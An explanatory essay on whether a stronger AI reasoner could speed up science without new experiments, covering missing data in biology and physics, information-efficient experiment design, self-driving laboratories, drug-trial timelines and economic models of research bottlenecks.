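Complete genomes seem to account for most of the heritability that earlier studies missed. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues analyzed about 350,000 complete genomes and estimated that the variants in them account for nearly 90% of the heritability found in family studies, averaged over 34 traits. Finding the individual variants responsible will take much larger samples.

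### How cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists can also switch genes on or off in thousands of cells and measure how the activity of every other gene changes. They can't test every combination, because about 20,000 genes make 200 million pairs. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks on data from tens of millions of mostly unaltered cells, hoping to predict the effects of changes that nobody has made.

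In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes in pairs. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. One baseline combined the two single effects. For example, if raising one gene's activity doubles the activity of a third gene, and raising another's triples it, the baseline predicts that raising both will multiply it by six. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. When predicting the effect of changing a gene that was not changed in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the effects seen in training.

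The team then kept the linear model fixed and changed the data it used. Gene data from large collections of ordinary cells helped only slightly more than random numbers. Data from experiments that had altered genes in another type of cell helped much more, and with them the linear model beat every deep-learning model. We should expect this if the problem is identifiability, because data from ordinary cells show which genes vary together but not which ones control the others.

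The result doesn't prove that a better reasoner would also fail. Later in 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that common scoring methods barely distinguish a good prediction from one that just predicts the average. With better-calibrated scores, they found that deep-learning models do outperform uninformative baselines, so part of the apparent failure came from the scoring. These models were also small, and learned little of the biological literature on how genes control each other.

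Even so, measurements of this kind leave out a lot, as Kejun Ying's comparison with a count of a book's letters suggests.

### Facts that nobody recorded

The usual way of measuring gene activity in a cell kills the cell, so nobody can follow the same cell over time. According to Transformer, if a tumour stops responding to a drug, a biopsy shows some of its cells at one moment, but not how the population changed. A tumour grown in a dish is easier to watch but lacks the rest of the body. The article concludes that AI can't simulate the progression of a disease that nobody has fully recorded inside a living body.

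Existing data can reveal part of a tumour's history, because present-day cells carry traces of their past. A mutation found in every cell of a tumour probably arose before one found in only some of them. In 2020 Moritz Gerstung and colleagues used such clues to reconstruct part of the history of 2,658 cancers, mostly from single samples, and found that important mutations often occur years or even decades before diagnosis. But a line of cells that died out may leave no trace, and DNA doesn't record what the immune system was doing at the time.

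Hospital records contain a laboratory result only if a doctor ordered the test. Suppose doctors test 40 of 100 patients for lactate, and 30 have high levels, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. If doctors chose the patients who looked sickest, the results don't show how many of the other 60 have high levels. It could be none or all of them, so the true share among the 100 lies between 30% and 90%. The test orders are also informative. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that for most common tests, whether and when a doctor orders one predicts three-year survival regardless of the result.

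An AI trained on such records learns about doctors' habits along with patients' bodies. Researchers sometimes try to separate the two by comparing hospitals, assuming that biology is the same everywhere while habits differ. Shahin and colleagues prove that this comparison can't establish that the biology is the same. In one of their examples, patients whose records look identical to the AI have outcomes that differ by 9.6 percentage points between hospitals, although the disease works the same way at each. Whenever a model with the same biology at every hospital produces a difference in the comparison, another model in which the biology differs fits the records equally well. Hospitals can solve the problem by performing suitable tests on every patient, but they can't do this for patients they treated years ago.

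Physicists also lose data, but deliberately. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful particle accelerator, register up to 30 million collisions a second, far too many to store. In *Physics Is Different*, Smidt (2026) explains that custom electronics select about one in 4,000 within microseconds, and software then discards most of those. The experiments also store a small random sample in case the filters are biased. If a future theory predicts a rare event that the filters rejected, physicists will probably have to run the collider again.

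### Quantum gravity

In quantum gravity, data are missing because no collider can reach the energies that matter, not because a filter discarded them. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong near the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts. The LHC's collisions reach 1.36 × 10¹³ electronvolts, about a million billion times less. With the same technology, a collider would need a radius of hundreds of light years to reach the Planck energy.

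A better analysis of existing collisions won't reveal the effects of quantum gravity. By a common rule of thumb, quantum gravity changes the outcome of a collision by a fraction equal to the square of the ratio between the collision's energy and the Planck energy, which is about 10⁻³⁰ at the LHC. Detecting a change that small in a collision rate would take around 10⁶⁰ collisions. If the LHC had been running since the Big Bang at 30 million collisions a second, it would have produced only about 10²⁵. Theories with large extra dimensions predict much bigger effects, but experiments at the LHC have found no sign of them.

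Astronomical data can do better, because tiny effects add up over long distances. Some proposals imply that high-energy light travels very slightly slower than other light. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of 31 billion electronvolts from an explosion more than seven billion light years away. If light slowed in proportion to its energy divided by the Planck energy, the photon should have arrived about a second late. It arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the burst, and data from an explosion seen in 2022 ruled out an effect even a tenth as large. These observations count against the proposals that predict such a delay, but the best-known version of string theory doesn't predict one.

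The oldest light in the universe is another source of evidence. If the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments, as most cosmologists think, quantum fluctuations of gravity should have left a faint pattern in the polarisation of this light. Telescopes haven't found the pattern, which limits the energy of that period to at most about a trillion times the LHC's. But we have only one sky to observe, and the broadest pattern that cosmologists use in this light has five independent components. Even a perfect telescope would therefore leave an uncertainty of about 63% in the average strength that a theory should predict for that pattern.

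Checking theories for consistency can eliminate some of them without new data. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) suggests three checks for any candidate theory of quantum gravity. It should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting the hole's microscopic states, keep the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible. In November, Anthropic's Claude used consistency to find the exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Ren Pingsheng notes in a 2026 article for the Chinese science outlet Fanpu that the result doesn't directly describe our universe.

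Nobody knows how many theories would pass every check. If only one did, existing data might already be sufficient in principle, much as a few assumptions almost completely determine Einstein's equations. But string theory, by a common estimate, allows 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of universe, and picking one would take about 1,660 bits. The measured constants of particle physics together have perhaps a hundred significant digits, or about 330 bits. The list of known particles and forces adds more, but probably not enough. Physicists also can't calculate the constants for most of these universes, so computation is a problem as well as data.

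A recent attempt at a quantum theory of gravity suggests that there is still plenty of room for better reasoning. On November 25, 2026, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a theory that he had developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra. Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. They concluded that it solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. None of these objections depends on a missing measurement. Oppenheim has not checked every detail, but he is confident that the paper doesn't establish its claims. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more positive and told reporters that it makes some progress, according to China's Science and Technology Daily.

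Physicists disagree about which shortage matters more. In Kagan-Kans's interviews, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin said the problem is a lack of experiments, since there are plenty of ideas. Daniel Harlow of MIT pointed out that a computer can't certify a theory of quantum gravity the way it can certify a proof, because nobody is sure what the rules are. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard thinks this obstacle is temporary. According to a Chinese account of the interviews, he expects AI to carry out most of the creative steps by next summer and to be beyond human understanding a year later.

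Farmer (2026) argues in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that even a theory that fits all existing data would need testing against new observations. Farmer gives less weight to explaining a known result, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, than to predicting an unknown one. Under Bayes' rule, it doesn't matter whether the theory or the result came first, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit. That is hard to check when an AI can write thousands of theories and discard those that disagree with the data. Correctly predicting an unmeasured result would remove this doubt, but the proposed theories of quantum gravity differ most at energies that no planned experiment can reach.

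## How many new experiments would a stronger reasoner need?

Nobody can build a collider that reaches the Planck energy, but in most fields, such as biology, researchers can usually make the measurements they lack, given enough money and time. A stronger reasoner could speed up research in these fields by needing fewer measurements than people do, or by finding quicker ways to make them.

### "Thinkism"

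In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, he attacks a scenario much like Yudkowsky's from 2006, in which an AI solves protein folding within hours and has nanotechnology days later. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He writes that thought alone won't reveal how cells age, and that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works "simply by reading all the known scientific literature in the world". He also writes that none could get from past nuclear experiments to working fusion in a day.

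Part of Kelly's objection is that scientists don't have enough of the right data on ageing, and the evidence on cause and effect suggests he is right. But he goes too far when he says physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a collider. Physicists worked out an upper limit on the Higgs boson's mass before any collider could produce the particle.

Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because researchers have to wait for processes such as cell metabolism. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so it takes about that long to find out whether a drug extends its life. Kelly adds that simulations don't avoid the delay, because researchers have to check them against the real process at its own pace.

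Kelly accepts that AI could speed up discovery significantly, but he rules out a flood of discoveries within a day or a year of its arrival. A tenfold acceleration spread over decades would be consistent with his essay. In a later version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that the most persistent or imaginative scientists often do better than the smartest ones.

### Fewer, faster and better-chosen tests

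Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They agree that experiments would limit very fast thinkers, and they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two of those hours spent travelling on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

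They think the comparison is too pessimistic, because better thinking can also reduce the time spent on experiments. A better reasoner might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a faster test that is just as reliable. It could run many tests at once and untangle the combined results. It could also build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers already do a little of this. They test software constantly because it is easy to change, but they plan a space probe for years and pack it with instruments. If thinking took very little time or effort, it would make sense to plan every experiment as carefully as a space probe.

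The supplement's main example is general relativity, which it says went eight years without a test on new data. It says the delay did science little harm because Mercury's orbit already supported the theory. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein made his first, incorrect prediction of how starlight bends. The finished theory was tested on new data after only three and a half years.

An earlier test might have helped Einstein. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to photograph an eclipse in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. Good photographs would have shown starlight bending twice as much as Einstein's draft theory predicted, a year before he abandoned the draft. A reasoner that made no mathematical mistakes wouldn't have needed the photographs, but they could have saved a fallible one a year of work on the wrong theory.

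Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with satellites could test relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks. The effect is easily large enough to measure, since a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, and a good atomic clock drifts by a tiny fraction of that. But any theory that obeys the equivalence principle, including Nordström's, predicts practically the same gain. The comparison would therefore provide overwhelming evidence against Newton's absolute time but almost none for Einstein's theory over Nordström's.

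The supplement's example of building for both possibilities also involves a satellite. In 1977 American engineers launched a test satellite for GPS with a relativistic correction that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched it on. Hedging was easy because there were only two possibilities and a switch could choose between them, whereas a doctor with ten theories of a disease can't hedge by giving the patient ten drugs.

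*Think Twice* (2013), an early reply to Kelly, also predicts that experiments would be faster, smaller, better chosen and run in parallel. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. It quotes at length from a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the advantages of machine minds, such as speed and the ability to copy themselves.

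*Think Twice* argues that small amounts of data can be very informative, citing a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. Someone who knows 5,000 faces needs only about 12 bits to pick one out, and the participants had seen Napoleon's portrait before, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the slowest parts of a civilisation hold back the rest, and that particle accelerators have no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

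### Expected information gain

The claim that ten experiments could replace a thousand is sometimes literally true. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment's worth by how much it should reduce uncertainty. If hypothesis i has probability pᵢ, the uncertainty in bits is

H = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

The expected information gain of an experiment is H now minus the average H after the experiment, with each possible result weighted by its probability. A reasoner can calculate this before running the experiment, so it can compare thousands of possible experiments and run only the best.

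Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds blocks an enzyme, and each is equally likely to be that compound. The uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Testing a single compound will almost certainly give a negative result, so the expected information gain is only 0.011 bits. Testing a mixture of 500 compounds is equally likely to give a positive or negative result, so the expected gain is one bit.

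If we test the compounds one at a time, we need about 500 tests on average. If each test halves the remaining candidates, we need ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. We can prepare all ten mixtures in advance. We number the compounds from 0 to 999 as ten-digit binary numbers, and put a compound in mixture 1 if its first digit is 1, in mixture 2 if its second digit is 1, and so on. If the active compound is number 613, which is 1001100101 in binary, mixtures 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 will test positive and the others negative. We get the compound's number by writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one, in order.

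| Method | Tests | Time, if each test takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| One compound after another | about 500 on average | about 42 years |
| Every compound separately, all at once | 1,000 | 1 month |
| Halving the candidates step by step | 10 | 10 months |
| Ten overlapping mixtures, all at once | 10 | 1 month |

Running experiments in parallel can save calendar time even if they aren't cleverly chosen, as long as the laboratory can pay for them. *Think Twice* describes a machine that carries out 1,536 chemical experiments in a single cycle.

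If 10% of test results are wrong, each result carries at most 0.53 bits, so the minimum rises to about 19 tests. A simple design that tests each of the ten mixtures five times and takes the majority result uses 50 tests and identifies the right compound about 92% of the time. The one-at-a-time method needs ten times as many tests even when there are no errors.

### When the candidates cannot be split

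The tenfold or fiftyfold reduction requires tests that divide the candidates evenly, and often no such test exists. Compounds in a mixture can react with each other or become too dilute to detect. Nobody can give 500 experimental drugs to one patient. A codebreaker who tries one key learns nothing about most other keys.

Pooling also becomes less useful when many candidates are positive, because most mixtures then test positive. Peter Ungar proved in 1960 that if each candidate independently has more than about a 38% chance of being positive, no pooling scheme needs fewer tests on average than testing each one separately.

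No experimental design can separate two hypotheses that predict the same result in every feasible experiment, as with non-identifiable causes. The calculation also assumes that the right answer is on the list. If none of the 1,000 compounds works, every mixture will test negative and the researchers will have to look beyond the list. A reasoner that is better at choosing what to put on the list may therefore save more experiments than one with a better testing scheme.

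Yudkowsky and Soares suggest replacing a slow, reliable test with many fast, less reliable ones. Suppose a three-year trial gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and a one-week test on cells gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. For a drug with an even chance of working, the trial provides up to 0.71 bits of information about whether it works, and the cell test up to 0.12. If the cell tests' errors were independent, about eleven of them would provide as much information as the trial. This is more than the six you get by dividing 0.71 by 0.12, because each further test partly repeats what the earlier ones showed.

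But cell tests often share the same errors, because cells in a dish lack the rest of the body. If all the tests go wrong for the same reason, a thousand of them provide no more than 0.12 bits. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. Checking for irregular heartbeats was a quick test, and the drugs passed it. In 1989, a trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs more than doubled them.

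### How much have automated laboratories saved?

Self-driving laboratories already choose experiments in roughly this way. A program predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It picks an experiment that looks promising or informative, a robot carries it out, and the program updates its predictions. Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the conditions that give the best value of some property, such as the efficiency of a solar cell.

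Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how many experiments such programs save. They use the acceleration factor,

AF = n_ref / n_AL,

where n_AL is the number of experiments the program needs to reach a given performance and n_ref is the number a reference method needs. Across the published comparisons the median was 6. If we choose experiments at random, it takes about 69 to have an even chance of hitting the top 1% of conditions. With an acceleration factor of 6, a program would need about 12.

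Individual results vary widely. In a simulation based on measurements of 2,121 catalysts, a program found top performers in as few as one-twentieth of the experiments that random selection needed. In a real experiment on solar-cell films, with 85 sets of conditions, Bayesian optimisation found four times as many good films as an evenly spread sample. In another simulation, 100 guided steps did as well as 10,000 random ones. The savings tend to rise with the number of variables, since random choices cover a large space thinly.

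The factor of 6 overstates the program's advantage over a chemist, because the usual reference method is random sampling and chemists don't choose experiments at random. If a good chemist needs only a third as many experiments as a random sampler, the program's advantage over the chemist is a factor of 2. Only about 40% of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues examined reported any comparison, and many of these comparisons replayed old data instead of running new experiments. Researchers may also be less likely to publish comparisons in which their program did worse.

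The figure is probably too low in another respect for a much stronger reasoner. Standard Bayesian optimisation starts with almost no chemical knowledge, so it has to learn from each campaign what a reasoner familiar with the literature would already know. It also follows a fixed procedure. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) removes this restriction by letting the program act on intermediate measurements, so that it could, for example, skip the final test on a sample that already looks poor.

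Optimising a known property is also easier than finding out how something works. In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* announced a robot scientist that tries to find out how yeast works. It combines language models with automated logical reasoning to identify open biological questions, recommend experiments and update its stored knowledge with the results. Yeast is a favourable subject because it grows quickly and biologists know its genes and metabolism well.

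Automated laboratories still need people. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that robots now work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, and asks whether they can be trusted to get it right. The automated laboratory that misidentified its 43 "new" materials shows that they can get it wrong, and producing wrong results faster doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed.

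### Waiting for patients

Medicine has some of the longest delays. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program searching for a mathematical construction can check each candidate at negligible cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how much of a drug's development time can come after it is designed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received a dose on September 9, 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if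 all goes well. The whole process would then have taken 10 to 11 years. If the AI had designed the drug instantly, the total would have been only about a seventh shorter.

Better reasoning can make such a trial smaller by identifying a more effective drug. Suppose untreated patients lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year, a drug halves the loss, and the change varies between patients with a standard deviation of 300 millilitres. A trial needs about 190 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. A drug that stopped the loss entirely would need only about 50, because doubling the effect cuts the required number to a quarter. But a trial that measures the loss over a year takes at least a year with either drug.

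Testing a drug's safety takes many patients as well as time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial must treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect appears only after two years, the trial must last at least two years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it. Confirming that the sign is reliable usually requires waiting the full two years at least once.

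### More ideas than tests

Some scientists who use today's AI already generate hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

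A backlog of untested ideas can grow quickly. If a laboratory has 12 ideas a year and can test 10, the backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the number of ideas and raises the number of tests to 11, the backlog grows by 13 a year.

This is good evidence that testing limits research with current AI. It is weaker evidence about a much stronger reasoner, which might discard most of the ideas after comparing them with existing data. Having many untested hypotheses does little harm if the best ones are ranked first. The survey also measured scientists' perceptions, and a quarter of them perceived the opposite.

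### Marginal returns to intelligence

Forecasts of AI-driven science depend heavily on how many experiments remain and how long they take. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggests asking how much a task would benefit from more intelligence, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He borrows the idea from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics.

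Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells. A few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than the number of experiments. He also thinks many of them could have been made earlier. His example is CRISPR, which biologists had known about since the 1980s but didn't use for general gene editing until some 25 years later.

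The example is weaker than he suggests. Working out what CRISPR does depended partly on newly sequenced viral genomes, so the 25-year delay was due partly to missing data and not only to slow thinking.

Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments have to be done one after another and some will fail. A hypothetical ten-year medical project might involve four years of thinking and analysis, three years of laboratory experiments and a three-year trial. If AI makes the thinking and analysis instantaneous, the project takes six years. If AI also needs only a sixth as many experiments, in line with the median for self-driving laboratories, the project takes 3.5 years and is 2.9 times as fast. Cutting the experiments to a hundredth would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. With a sixth of the experiments and a six-month trial, it would be ten times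 as fast.

AI could run many such projects at once, so the number of new treatments might rise tenfold even if each took 3.5 years. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If a century of progress contains a chain of ten projects, each needing the result of the one before, the chain would still take 35 years. To fit it into a decade, each project would have to take no more than a year. Amodei expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish. He points out that mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work.

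The vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because trials can produce results quickly during a pandemic. Pfizer's trial recorded 170 infections among some 43,000 people within a few months, 162 of them in the placebo group. A drug that prevents dementia could work just as well, but a trial could take many years to show it. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, and thinks the most important need there may be a reliable biological marker that shows early whether a treatment works.

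Others consider his forecast too cautious. In an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided. Yudkowsky had earlier treated the matter as unsettled. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, according to the summary *New report*, he asked how much, if at all, the technologies for sensing and manipulating the world would hold back faster thinkers.

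### When the slowest step limits the whole

Economists have tried to make these intuitions precise. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, done by people or by machines, and combines their outputs r(j) into a rate of progress proportional to

[∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ).

The number θ measures how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. When θ is 1, great strength in one task can make up for weakness in another. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean and makes weak tasks matter far more.

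Suppose research consists of thinking and experimenting, and progress is the harmonic mean of their outputs. Each gets half the budget and has an output of 1, so progress is also 1. If thinking becomes infinitely productive and experimenting stays the same, progress rises only to 2. The laboratory can then move its whole budget to experiments, which doubles their output and raises progress to 4. In general, if s is the share of spending that initially goes to tasks AI doesn't improve, progress can speed up by a factor of at most 1/s².

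About a third of research spending currently goes on things other than labour, such as equipment, materials and buildings. Jones calculates the first three limits in the table below, and the last follows from the same formula.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Share of current spending on other tasks | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
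| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of human research tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| Half of the non-labour tasks and 90% of human research tasks | 7/30 | 18 |

The limit of 225 assumes that microscopes, telescopes and trial sites also become infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour tasks stay as they are, the limit falls to 18. The forecast then depends on how many experiments are needed. If a stronger reasoner chose better experiments, making each remaining physical task six times as productive, the limit would rise to about 55.

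Jones concludes that AI could speed up pure mathematics and software enormously but might accelerate drug development and particle physics only modestly. With θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks people now do to make research ten times as fast, however intelligent it was. These initial speed-ups would fade if discoveries became harder to find.

The value of θ is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from an earlier study of hundreds of research fields, in which the median was about −1. But that study compared the contributions of different team members and didn't measure how well thought can replace experiments. Jones also argues that computers already do arithmetic vastly faster than people, yet this hasn't dramatically sped up progress in economics.

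*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more dramatic forecast. It estimates that achieving a century of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, allowing for discoveries becoming harder and researchers duplicating each other's work. It rounds this up to 1,000 and multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which raises the requirement to 10,000-fold growth. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, 1,000 times the growth required.

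The extra factor of ten rests on the assumption that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments, which is false in Jones's model with θ = −1. In that model, once AI can do its own tasks with almost no effort, another thousandfold increase in thinking adds almost nothing, so the huge margin in Forethought's calculation would do little to make up for a mistake about experiments.

Even so, the two forecasts conflict less than they seem. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration, and the last row of the table allows for up to 18-fold. Both forecasts require AI to take over most of the work of human researchers. Forethought also argues that abundant thought would lead to extremely well-designed experiments, new uses for old data and more simulation, and that robots could eventually run far more experiments in parallel.

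They differ more on how progress in separate fields adds up. Forethought averages progress across fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. Jones expects slow fields to hold back the whole economy, much as slow tasks hold back a single project, and thinks health works similarly. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in the United States, because most of the people saved would later die of something else.
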